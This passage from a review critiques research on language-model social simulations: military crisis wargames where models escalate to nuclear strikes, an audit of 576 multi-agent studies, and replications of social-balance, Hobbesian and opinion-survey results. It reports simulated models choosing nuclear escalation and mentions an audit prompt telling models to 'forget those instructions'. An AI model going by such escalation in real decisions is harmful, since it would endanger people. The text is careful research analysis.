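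No people took part in the haggling, so the 30% for separate agents isn't necessarily more realistic than the 94%. Human judges found the scripted conversations more natural than those between separate agents, which were long-winded, but such judgments are weak evidence of realism, as they were for Smallville. Zhou and colleagues examined Smallville's program and found that its initial version scripted social interactions, which the original paper hadn't reported. So when one of Isabella's neighbours accepted her invitation to the Valentine's Day party, the model may have written the invitation and the reply as parts of one script.

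### Eight nations and twenty-seven moves

Simulated international crises test whether conflicts build to a climax, which is another convention of stories. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations named after colours. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy wrote its private reasoning and chose from 27 moves, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which began without conflict.

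They scored moves by severity:

| Kind of move | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

On this scale, a nation that makes six peaceful moves and one non-violent escalation scores zero, so a positive average is easy to reach. The change in score over time is more informative. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. The other models' averages were also higher at the end than at the start in every scenario, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 days.

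These curves match only part of a typical plot. Scores sometimes jumped by more than 50% in a day, which looks dramatic. But stories usually resolve a conflict after its climax, and these simulations didn't, though they may have been too short to do so.

The most striking evidence of fiction came from GPT-4-Base, the only base model in the study. When it played the nation Orange, it produced the opening text of *Star Wars*, with its rebel spaceships and Death Star, as its private reasoning. Another time, it addressed its reasoning to Morpheus, the name of a character in *The Matrix*. So a prompt about rival powers can lead a base model to continue with text from a film, as we would expect if it uses the prompt to infer what kind of text it is continuing.

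The film didn't determine what happened next, however. After reciting the text about a civil war, Orange made a defence agreement with Blue and started formal peace negotiations. In other turns, the model's reasoning was a copy of part of its instructions, or "blahblah blahblah blah". GPT-4-Base chose nuclear moves often, in 7.08% of cases in the scenario without an initial conflict, compared with 0.21% for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-4. But its nuclear attacks look more like nearly random choices than a war plot, because it spread its choices over the 27 moves far more evenly than the other models did. A perfectly even spread would give each move 3.7%.

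Rivera and colleagues suggest another link to the training text. Scholars of international relations mostly study how conflicts escalate rather than how they calm down, so models may have learned more about escalation. Rivera and colleagues say this still needs testing. If it is true, the models would be inheriting an academic field's interests rather than a story convention.

The set-up could also explain some of the escalation. The prompts gave the nations conflicting goals, and some nations wanted to change the world order. When the researchers removed the goals, GPT-3.5 made significantly fewer violent and nuclear moves, though none of the changes to the prompt significantly altered any model's average escalation score. Another change told the models that everything was purely a simulation with no effect on human lives. If models escalate because they take a crisis for fiction, this might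 have made them escalate more. They didn't do so significantly, but with only ten runs per version, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

### Simulated teams against experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had human players, unlike the study by Rivera and colleagues. 214 national security experts formed 48 teams and played a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams advised the president in two rounds, with 21 possible actions in total. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game.

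GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from people in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first round, all three models made the cautious choice to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to make the aggressive choice to use a new AI weapon for targeting.

A single model wrote each team's whole discussion, much as in Zhou and colleagues' scripts, and produced what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue. Yet longer discussions led to more aggressive decisions. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o exceeded it. So a simulated group whose members agree with each other won't necessarily treat outsiders peacefully.

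The two rounds allow a rough test of whether simulations escalate more readily than people. Among teams that had favoured de-escalation in the first round, 65% of human teams were aggressive in the second, compared with 73% of teams simulated by GPT-4, 85% by GPT-3.5 and 86% by GPT-4o. Some increase was to be expected, because the second round began with the AI weapon killing members of a Chinese maritime militia. The additional 8 to 21 points among simulated teams are consistent with a tendency towards climax, but the human figure is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction.

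Another result fits poorly with the idea that the models were writing drama. In a story, we would expect a team of sociopaths to act differently from a team of pacifists. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, but the teams' choices didn't differ significantly.

Earlier computer models also escalated in wargames. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2021 study by J. R. Emery of early US military efforts to replace human wargame players with computer models. Play became more "rational", but it also involved more nuclear weapons. Those programs had not learned from novels or films, so simulated wars can escalate without the influence of stories. A program may escalate simply because the game leaves out much of what makes people hesitate.

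### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of these GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, which a random "accident" built into the game then escalated. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

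GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, typically going as far as threatening cities, whereas without one it typically went no further than the forward deployment of nuclear weapons. Of the 12 games with deadlines, six ended within two turns of the deadline, and in two of those the decisive nuclear strike came on the last possible turn.

This looks like the plot of a thriller, but the rules are enough to explain it. Let g be what a player gains by striking now, c the cost of the enemy's later retaliation, and q the probability that there will be a later turn. Striking pays if

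g > q × c

On the last turn q is zero, so any gain is enough. If a game reached its deadline, whoever held more territory won, and the rules deducted nothing for ruined cities. A player who was behind therefore had a strong reason to wait for the final turn and then strike, whether or not it had learned from thrillers.

The rules also explain much of the reluctance to concede. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A threat against cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat until someone had used a nuclear weapon. A player who noticed how the territory shifted would learn that conceding loses territory and that using a small nuclear weapon makes later threats more effective.

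The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that backing down would make allies defect. Another described failing to strike first as certain destruction and included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A third mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered". Payne treats the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons as a challenge to the view that a strong norm forbids it. Because the instructions favored escalation, the result is weaker evidence about the norm than it would be in a game with a neutral briefing and a reward for compromise.

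Payne also based the two fictional countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. One country's president is young, Harvard-educated and afraid of looking weak. The other country is led by a party leader of humble origins who is fond of dramatic gestures. Payne considers the objection that these details prompted the models to replay the Cold War, and answers that the three models behaved very differently given the same descriptions, and that the real Cold War crises ended without the use of nuclear weapons.

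That is a good argument that the models didn't replay history. It is a weaker argument that they didn't draw on fiction or strategic writing about the Cold War, in which nuclear weapons do get used. Payne lists the models' lack of fear and Cold War strategic literature, which treated small nuclear weapons as usable, among the possible reasons for what the models did. Differences between models don't rule out a shared source either, since it could have influenced each model to a different degree.

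One game is evidence against a general tendency for simulated events to build to a climax. GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the scenario about allies, which had no deadline. The crisis went on for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons, although one side was slowly losing territory throughout.

To separate the effect of plot from that of incentives, researchers could keep the text of a scenario and change only the scoring, so that a compromise on the last turn scores higher than a strike. If the models still struck at the deadline, a story convention would become a much better explanation. Payne's games can't distinguish the two effects, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in their stakes.

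### Checking simulations against a record

Real crises would be a better comparison than either rules or experts, but there are few of them. As Payne notes, the record covers only about 80 years and contains no great-power crisis in which anyone used a nuclear weapon. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes WarAgent, a simulation of the two world wars. Simulations of past wars can be checked against what happened, but the models were trained on texts that describe how those wars ended.

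*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It sorts models' moves in an invented dispute over Greenland into the categories of the International Crisis Behavior dataset and compares them with what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. The model doesn't have to reproduce any particular crisis, because the comparison is between how often each kind of move occurs. But a dataset of crises leaves out disputes that never became crises, so it will make real states look more dramatic than they usually are.

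Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit whose users are AI agents. The agents mostly post as themselves rather than playing described people, so the site is only indirectly relevant to simulated societies. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook's first six months with the six months on Reddit after January 2008, when users could first create their own communities there. It found that Moltbook was less coherent and its users were less inclined to respond to one another. Story conventions would be unlikely to produce that difference, because a plot depends on characters who react to each other.

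Some of Moltbook's content is more like fiction. Early on, agents spread "Crustafarianism", a religion concerned with memory and identity, and machines starting a religion could be the plot of a science-fiction novel. But *Let There Be Claws* (2026) points out that the public posts can't show how much of this came from the agents and how much from the people prompting them.

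## Do simulated societies act out theories from textbooks?

Language models have learned from social scientists' books and papers, which include theories about how rumours spread, how friendships form and why people accept a ruler. If a simulated society behaves as one of these theories predicts, the match may be evidence about real societies, or it may mean only that the simulation already contained the theory. The model may have learned it from the training text. Researchers can also introduce it by telling the agents how to behave or by writing rules that allow hardly any other outcome.

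### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies from 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026, in which language models interact in groups. The name comes from the initials of six requirements:

| Requirement | What it means | Studies that met it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85.4 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6 |
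| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5 |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | Fewer than half of six test models can identify the experiment | 37.7 |
| Realism | The researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36.1 |

The percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge. Only 14 of the 576 met all six requirements.

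To measure recognition, the auditors showed each study's prompts to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They then told the models to forget those instructions and name the experiment and the social phenomenon behind it. On average, the models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 95% for games in which players divide money, a setup economists have studied for decades, but only 25% for open-ended agent societies.

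These figures probably overstate how often recognition affects a simulation. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not make the connection while playing a part, and the auditors gave a strong hint by asking whether the instructions replicated a social experiment. Some of the answers also required no knowledge of the literature. If a prompt tells two agents to negotiate, for example, the study is obviously about negotiation. Recognition also doesn't guarantee the textbook result, since models sometimes state an effect correctly and then fail to act it out.

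In a pilot with 39 papers and older models, the recognition rate was 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot used a different set of studies, which could explain part of the rise.

The result for minimal control is even less reliable. The six models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered the agents too much, but they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 approved 28.0% of them, while Gemini 3.7 Flash approved 73.1%.

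### Friends, enemies and a third person

The audit can't show whether recognition changes what agents do. To find out, *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated five published simulations with and without the suspected flaws. The most instructive concerns social balance, a theory that the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946. According to Heider, people feel uneasy unless their relationships follow four rules: the friend of a friend is a friend, the enemy of a friend is an enemy, the friend of an enemy is an enemy, and the enemy of an enemy is a friend.

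If each of the three relationships among three people is either friendly or hostile, there are eight possible patterns. Heider's rules count four as balanced, the one where all three people are friends and the three where two friends share an enemy. In 1967 James Davis proposed a looser version that also allows three mutual enemies. Five of the eight patterns then count as balanced, so relationships assigned by coin toss would be balanced 62.5% of the time.

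The simulation has a different chance rate, however. In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) let each of three agents hold its own view of the other two, so one agent could like another who disliked it. This gives six one-way ties and 64 possible patterns. A group counted as balanced only if both views in every pair matched, which leaves the same five balanced patterns. The chance rate is therefore 5 in 64, or 7.8%.

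Cisneros-Velarde started groups from each of the 64 patterns ten times and let the agents revise their views for ten rounds. An agent read in its prompt, for example, that it had a positive opinion of Individual 1 and that Individual 1 had a negative opinion of Individual 2. The agent then answered whether its new opinion of Individual 1 would be negative or positive.

Llama 3 70B reached balance in 18.75% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and on which ties the prompt mentioned. Changing only the word for the ties from "appraisals" to "opinions" lowered the rate from 100% to 18.75%. The smaller Llama 3 8B reached balance much more often with "opinions" than with "appraisals". A human tendency to avoid unbalanced triangles would hardly depend on which of these words was used.

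Simulations of other classic situations can be just as sensitive. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, 2026) reports that minor changes to the persona format and the game instructions shifted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by up to 76 percentage points in one model, while the same change shifted it by 1 point in another.

Mistral, the third model that Cisneros-Velarde tested, reached balance in 7.81% of runs in two of its five settings. The same share of starting patterns was already balanced, so the agents' revisions produced no net gain in balance. The ten repeats also added little information. Cisneros-Velarde had turned off random word choice, and all of Mistral's percentages are multiples of 1/64, as they would be if every repeat ended the same way.

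*The PIMMUR Principles* reran the simulation and found balance in 60.7% of 640 runs. Balance fell to 34.4% in a redesigned version, where the agents had different backgrounds, talked in a group, and had to work out from the conversation who liked whom. The paper concludes that the apparent tendency towards balance vanishes when agents have to rely on social inference.

"Vanishes" is too strong. The paper defines balance in terms of mutual friends and mutual enemies, which implies the chance rate of 7.8%, and 34.4% is more than four times that. But simple friendliness could also explain a result above chance. If each one-way tie is friendly with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of balance is

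q⁶ + 3q²(1 − q)⁴ + (1 − q)⁶

The first term is the probability that everyone likes everyone, the second covers two friends with a common enemy, and the third covers three mutual enemies. The total is about 8% for q = 0.5, 35% for q = 0.84, and 61% for q = 0.92. Agents who like most people will therefore often form balanced groups without following any of Heider's rules about enemies. This matters for the original study too, since the balanced groups of both Llama models were overwhelmingly made up of three friends. A better test would count only groups that contain some hostility.

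### What the redesign changed

The redesign changed several things at once, so the fall from 60.7% to 34.4% doesn't have a single cause. The researchers therefore also made the changes in steps. Letting the agents talk had almost no effect by itself. Giving them different backgrounds lowered the balanced share by 14 points, and hiding the theory lowered it by 26.

The whole redesign lowered it by 26.3 points, so the two effects can't be added together. The paper calls the versions "incremental". If that means each one kept the previous changes, hiding the theory contributed about 12 points beyond the effect of the different backgrounds. But the paper attributes the entire difference to the agents' awareness of the theory.

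Hiding the theory also meant hiding who liked whom, which the original prompt had stated. In the redesign, an agent could misjudge this, and one mistake is enough to leave a pair with mismatched views. Suppose the agents would have reached balance as often as before, but each of the six ties had a probability e of being wrong. Roughly (1 − e)⁶ of the balanced groups would remain balanced, so a 9% error rate would be enough to lower the share of balanced groups from 60.7% to 34.4%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar loss when their party guests could no longer see each other's lists of friends. To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers would have to leave the relationships visible and disguise only the experiment.

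The agents' stated reasons are more direct evidence, but the two papers differ on them. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that agents in the original set-up frequently cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the redesign, an agent who liked two people who were enemies would typically remark on the imbalance but stay friends with both, which breaks Heider's rules. Cisneros-Velarde, however, searched 230,400 answers from Llama 3 70B and found the phrase "social balance" in only three. The word "dissonance", which psychologists use for the discomfort of inconsistent attitudes, was more common, occurring in 13.8% of answers in the setting where this model always reached balance.

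The difference may be due to the models, since a newer one may be more likely to name a theory it has recognised. Cisneros-Velarde's prompts were also closer to a textbook than they needed to be, calling the agents "individuals" because sociologists often use that word. If a model infers the kind of text from the wording of the prompt, that word would lead it to draw more on sociology.

Neither study compared its groups with real friends and enemies. So we know that the amount of balance depends on how researchers set up the simulation, but not which version is more like people.

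### Rumours, herds and popular friends

In two of the other four reproductions, the original prompts had told the agents what to do. Liu and colleagues (2024), in a simulation of fake news, instructed agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. On average, 56% of the agents ended up believing the news, compared with 33% without the instruction. Agents without it often mentioned the need for independent verification, and almost all of their simulations about false scientific claims ended with nobody believing them. The higher figure partly reflected how well the model follows instructions, but the lower one isn't necessarily realistic, because real people don't reliably dismiss false scientific claims within five rounds of conversation.

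In the telephone game, by contrast, the cleaner design moved the result towards the textbook theory that rumours become distorted as they spread. In this game, a message passes along a chain of people, and the original prompt told each of 15 agents to pass it on as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster.

Cho and colleagues (2025) studied herd behaviour by telling a model how many others had chosen each answer to a question. *The PIMMUR Principles* replaced these totals with a round-table discussion. The odds that the model changed its answer were 1.54 times as high with the totals as with the discussion. The totals resemble a famous type of conformity experiment, so the model may have changed its answer more often partly because it recognised the setup. But the totals are also clearer evidence than a discussion,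 so someone trying to find the right answer has good reason to give them more weight.

The last reproduction is the best evidence against recitation. De Marzo and colleagues (2023) simulated a growing social network in which each newcomer chose friends after seeing how many friends everyone had. A well-known theory, preferential attachment, predicts that newcomers choose people in proportion to their popularity, which produces a few hubs with very many friends. The redesign removed the friend counts and let newcomers choose after talking to people one at a time.

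Hubs formed anyway. In both versions, the number of friends was consistent with a power law, in which the share of people with k friends falls in proportion to

1 ÷ k^α

The estimates of α were 1.90 for the original and 2.13 for the redesign. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.37 to 0.84, so the difference is not statistically significant, but with a network of only 300 agents, a sizeable difference can't be ruled out.

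The newcomers no longer saw how popular anyone was, so they can't have just applied the formula for preferential attachment to numbers in the prompt. But this doesn't confirm the theory, because copies of one model may all be drawn to the same friendly personalities, which would produce hubs even if popularity had no effect on anyone's choice. De Marzo and colleagues had already found that popularity varied widely when agents saw only names.

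### Classic experiments and new ones

Single experiments offer a simpler comparison than a whole society of agents, because researchers can test the same effect in a famous version and an unfamiliar one. The clearest example is the default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. The digital twins of Peng and colleagues showed it in the classic design but not in the new one, though a general tendency should have appeared in both.

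One pair of experiments can't settle the matter, since a new design differs from a classic one in subject and wording as well as fame. Training on texts that describe an effect is also clearly not enough for a model to reproduce it. The first test of twins from the same dataset used well-known experiments, and the twins reproduced only about half of the effects that people had shown. The experts who made forecasts for Peng and colleagues generally failed to predict what the twins would do, so researchers can't rely on intuition to decide which simulated effects to trust.

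Large replications give a better idea of how common the problem is. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) points out that some researchers repeat human experiments with models to find out whether models can replace people, while others want to learn how models differ from people. For the second purpose, a failed replication is as useful as a successful one.

The largest project of the first type is by Cui, Li and Zhou, who repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), the sizes of the simulated and human effects correlated at about 0.5, so the models gave some indication of which effects are large. But they overestimated the effects. Where people had shown no statistically significant effect, the models often showed one, in up to 83% of cases depending on the model.

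Recitation could explain this. Journals prefer to publish positive results, so a model trained on them would learn to predict that whatever a researcher changes will have an effect. Experimental materials also often make it easy to guess what the researcher hopes to find.

Under-dispersion would produce the same pattern without any recitation. Researchers usually report the size of an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. To test for significance, they divide the difference by its standard error, which for two groups of n people is

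SD × √(2 ÷ n)

and a result above about 2 counts as significant. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 0.2 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 1. The result is 1.4, which isn't significant. Now suppose simulated people show exactly the same difference, but their answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4. The result is 3.5, which is clearly significant, and the size of the effect rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Every average in the simulation is right, and the study still reports an effect that is too large and that people didn't significantly show.

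A non-significant result in a human study doesn't prove that there is no effect. Small studies often miss real effects, so the models may have been right in some of these cases. Comparing the raw differences between averages, with their uncertainty, would be more informative than counting significant results.

Famous findings that later failed to replicate would make a stronger test. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies, and only about a third of the repeats gave significant results. If a well-known study reported an effect of 0.6 and large repeats found 0.1, simulated people who show 0.6 are following the literature rather than the public. A simulated result near 0.1 is harder to interpret, because a recent model has probably also learned from articles about the failure. The most useful findings would be those that failed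 only after the model's training text ended.

Researchers can also vary the details of an experiment. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reran one study many times with different messages, samples and measures, as part of a project on 133 published results about the effects of media. If a result disappears under small changes, the model may have recited it. But human effects can also depend on such details, as the paper acknowledges, so the disappearance is only a warning sign unless researchers can compare it with human results.

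### A sovereign in eight steps

Theories can also enter through the rules of a simulation, as they did in an attempt to simulate the origin of the state. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would live in a war of all against all, and would escape it by submitting to a sovereign. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Artificial Leviathan* that agents running on GPT-3.5 began in such a war and escaped it the same way.

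Nine agents each began with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could concede or resist, and resisting led to a fight. An agent that conceded became the robber's subordinate, and the robber was expected to protect it.

In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single sovereign. In the run that the paper describes in detail, this took 21 days. Across 85 runs with various settings, behaviour changed markedly once there was a sovereign:

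| Share of all actions (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1 | 3.7 |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2 | 1.0 |
| Farming | 47.7 | 73.7 |
| Offers to trade | 13.2 | 22.8 |
| Trades accepted | 4.4 | 6.8 |

The simulation's rules mostly explain why a single sovereign emerged, though the result looks like a striking confirmation of Hobbes. Submission was permanent. An agent who submitted brought along its subordinates, and subordinates couldn't refuse when a superior robbed them. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise. Starting from nine, eight submissions always leave one sovereign. As long as there is some minimum chance each day that an independent agent gives in, this will eventually happen, even if the agents choose at random.

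This also casts doubt on the paper's robustness check. Dai and colleagues varied how aggressive and covetous the agents were and found little effect on the outcome. They take this as a sign that the simulation captures the structure of a social contract rather than the effects of particular settings. But the agents' personalities would also have little effect if the rules made the outcome nearly inevitable.

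The prompt accounts for much of the war of all against all. Dai and colleagues describe the starting conditions as scarcity, but a day's farming produced food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with 10 units of land would harvest an average of 5 units of food a day, enough for five days, so the agents had little need to rob anyone. However, the prompt described them as self-interested and gave them a desire for status, and the program assigned each one a desire for glory, which Hobbes lists among the causes of conflict.

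The submissions are more puzzling. The probability that agent A beat agent B in a fight was

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

and most agents had similar strength. Even an agent of strength 0.5 had a 40% chance against one of strength 0.9, and about two-thirds of agents fell between those values. The prompt told agents to concede only if they were absolutely sure that they would rarely win. Almost none of them were in that position, yet they conceded. Perhaps a few unlucky defeats were enough, since each agent's prompt listed its 30 most recent experiences. Agents with longer memories did submit sooner, which fits this explanation.

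The simulation's rules also produced some of the peace that followed, because a subordinate couldn't resist a superior. But no rule stopped the sovereign from robbing everyone every day, so the fall in robbery from 39.1% to 3.7% reflects choices the model made, though the prompt had described the superior as a protector. Agents made more trade offers under a sovereign, but they accepted about 30% of them, compared with a third before.

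One result contradicts Hobbes, who thought that reason leads people to seek peace. Dai and colleagues used the predictability of the model's choices to represent reason, because they had written the prompts so that the most likely answer was also the most rational one. When they made the model more predictable, agents took longer to submit to a sovereign or never did. At one setting, they did nothing but rob and resist. Predictability is a debatable stand-in for reason, but a model simply retelling *Leviathan* should not have produced this result.

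Dai and colleagues are fairly careful in their discussion, calling the simulation a "structurally Hobbesian" thought experiment rather than a model of any actual society. In the abstract they go further, saying that the match with Hobbes indicates that language models can replicate forces that may shape human societies. Two more runs would help show how much the language model contributed: one in which agents choose at random under the same rules, and one in which subordinates can leave.

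### Old models as a test of new platforms

*Artificial Leviathan* was a single experiment. Several groups now build general platforms for simulating societies, and they often try to show that these work by reproducing a classic result. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the main goals of 12 platforms, including its own. Of these, five aim to verify known behaviours, one to reproduce earlier studies, and four to match real data.

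*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that designs, runs and writes up simulations with little human help. One of its three demonstrations concerns the spread of culture, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simple model in 1997. In his model, neighbours are more likely to interact if they are similar, and each interaction makes them more similar. Different cultures can still survive side by side, because people with nothing in common stop interacting.

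The platform placed 100 agents on a grid and gave each one five cultural traits, such as music preference and diet, with five possible values per trait. Over 100 rounds, average similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.24, and about 65 distinct cultures remained at the end. The paper lists this case's validation as "Consistent with Axelrod's theory".

The simulation made similar neighbours more likely to interact, which is half of Axelrod's model, and the research question entered into the platform already mentioned this tendency, although Wang and colleagues emphasise that nobody gave the agents a social theory. The results also match Axelrod's model only loosely. Two agents with random traits agree on one trait in five on average, so 0.20 is the level expected by chance, and the rise to 0.24 means that the average pair went from sharing 1 trait to sharing 1.2. With so few values per trait,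 Axelrod's own simulations usually ended in a single culture across the whole grid, so the 65 cultures may only mean that the run ended early.

The platform's other two demonstrations are more convincing because they use data on people. One simulated 221 classrooms to compare three explanations of which pupils get a teacher's attention, and checked the answer against a Chinese education survey. The other simulated a game in which players contribute to a common fund, and found that followers respond mainly to how much the leader gives. When 120 people played the game, their results across conditions correlated at 0.915 with the simulated ones. The model's training text may well have included accounts of leaders who set an example, but that doesn't undermine the result, because the human players showed the same effect.

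*SOCIOVERSE2* also combines both kinds of evidence. One of its seven case studies reproduces classic models, while others use Chicago census data or estimate consumer confidence for months after the model's training text ends.

Reproducing a classic model is a sensible check on the software. If agents on a grid can't reproduce a result that follows from a few lines of arithmetic, the program probably has a bug. But it is much weaker evidence about people, and it loses what made the classic models valuable. In 1971, Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if nobody wants to live in a segregated one, as long as people move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The result was interesting because the simulated residents followed only that rule and had no information about segregation. A language model playing a resident has been trained on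 many descriptions of segregated cities, and probably of Schelling's result too. If segregation appears, we can no longer say that the rule was enough to cause it.

### How much a match is worth

The weakness of such matches can be put in numbers. Let r be the probability that a simulation reproduces a theory simply because the theory got in, through the training text, the prompt or the rules. Otherwise, suppose the simulation tracks real people to some extent, so that it matches the theory with probability a if the theory is true and b if it is false. The strength of a match as evidence is the ratio

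(r + (1 − r)a) ÷ (r + (1 − r)b)

For example, if a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and the theory could not have got in (r = 0), the ratio is 4.5, and a match would raise a reader's confidence in the theory from 50% to 82%. With the same a and b but r = 0.8, the ratio is only 1.17, and confidence would rise to 54%. Running the simulation another hundred times wouldn't help, because the theory could get into every run in the same way.

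A mismatch is different. Its strength is

((1 − r)(1 − a)) ÷ ((1 − r)(1 − b))

and r cancels out. With the same numbers the ratio is 1/8, which lowers confidence from 50% to 11% however likely recitation was beforehand. So when a model has read a theory and its agents nevertheless behave differently, researchers should pay more attention than when they behave as expected.

This assumes that the simulation tracks human behavior when it isn't reciting. If it doesn't, a and b are equal, and neither a match nor a mismatch is evidence about the theory. For example, the agents who stayed friends with two enemies may have done so because people often do, or because later training had made the model less likely to reject anyone.

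## How much comes from the training text and how much from later training?

Characters who accept every invitation and twins who trust strangers may be repeating what people write, or they may have the manners that assistants learn in later training. Most of the simulations described so far used models that had that later training, so their results alone can't separate the two explanations. Better evidence comes from comparing a base model with the assistant that developers made from it.

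### How later training can narrow answers

In later training, people often rate replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text because familiar wording is easy to read and seems truer. They call this typicality bias. To measure it, they took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings, where both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. A predictable reply may also be clearer, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the effect on the model would be the same.

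Suppose raters' scores rise by α for each unit of a reply's log-probability, and training penalises departures from the base model with strength β. For answers that are otherwise equally good, the best the model can do is to make

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Take a question of opinion on which people split 60/40, and a base model that reproduces the split. If γ is 7.3, the more popular answer's new probability is

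0.6^7.3 ÷ (0.6^7.3 + 0.4^7.3) = 0.95

and the split has become 95/5, although raters never objected to the minority's opinion. Zhang and colleagues' lower estimate of α is 0.57, which would give this exponent if β were about 0.09. But they estimated α from the average log-probability per token in whole replies, so the figure is only a rough guide to one-word survey answers.

Narrowing doesn't require biased raters. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, propose an "accuracy-optimization hypothesis", which they contrast with the view that the training text is simply a biased sample of opinion. If a share pᵢ of people hold opinion i and the model gives that answer with probability qᵢ, it matches a randomly chosen person with probability

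Σ pᵢqᵢ

which is highest when the model always gives the commonest answer. On the 60/40 question, a model that reproduces the split matches people 52% of the time, and one that always sides with the majority matches them 60% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute this incentive to language-model training in general, including next-word prediction. That part of the argument is mistaken. Next-word training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For the 60/40 question, the average penalty is

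−(0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q))

which is lowest at q = 0.6. It is 0.67 for a model that answers 60/40 and 1.23 for one that answers 95/5. So next-word training discourages this kind of narrowing, and the hypothesis fits only later training that rewards a single best answer.

The narrowing is clear in the study's data. GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answered questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants as 395 kinds of American, defined by sex, race, education and religion. In the real survey, more than 95% of a group's members gave the same answer in about 40% of groups on abortion and 30% on immigration. For GPT-4, the figures were about 80% and nearly 100%. The true difference is probably larger, because the survey's 6,475 respondents were spread over so many groups that many were tiny, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous. But all four models had been trained as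 assistants, so the study can't show at what stage of training the narrowing arose.

Later training can also shift the average answer. Developers teach assistants to be polite, cooperative and even-handed. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) argues that a model trained on people's approval learns to predict the behaviour people endorse, while real people also bluff and retaliate.

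### What SimBench measures

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of simulated answers. It draws on 20 existing datasets, including opinion surveys from several continents, personality tests, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. It has 7,167 questions about whole populations, such as American crowdworkers, and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

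A model has to predict what share of the group chose each option. The distance between its prediction and the real shares is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is also the share of answers that would have to change to make them match. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ average distance of an even split)

where the average is taken over all the questions in the same dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than spreading its answers evenly over the options scores 0.

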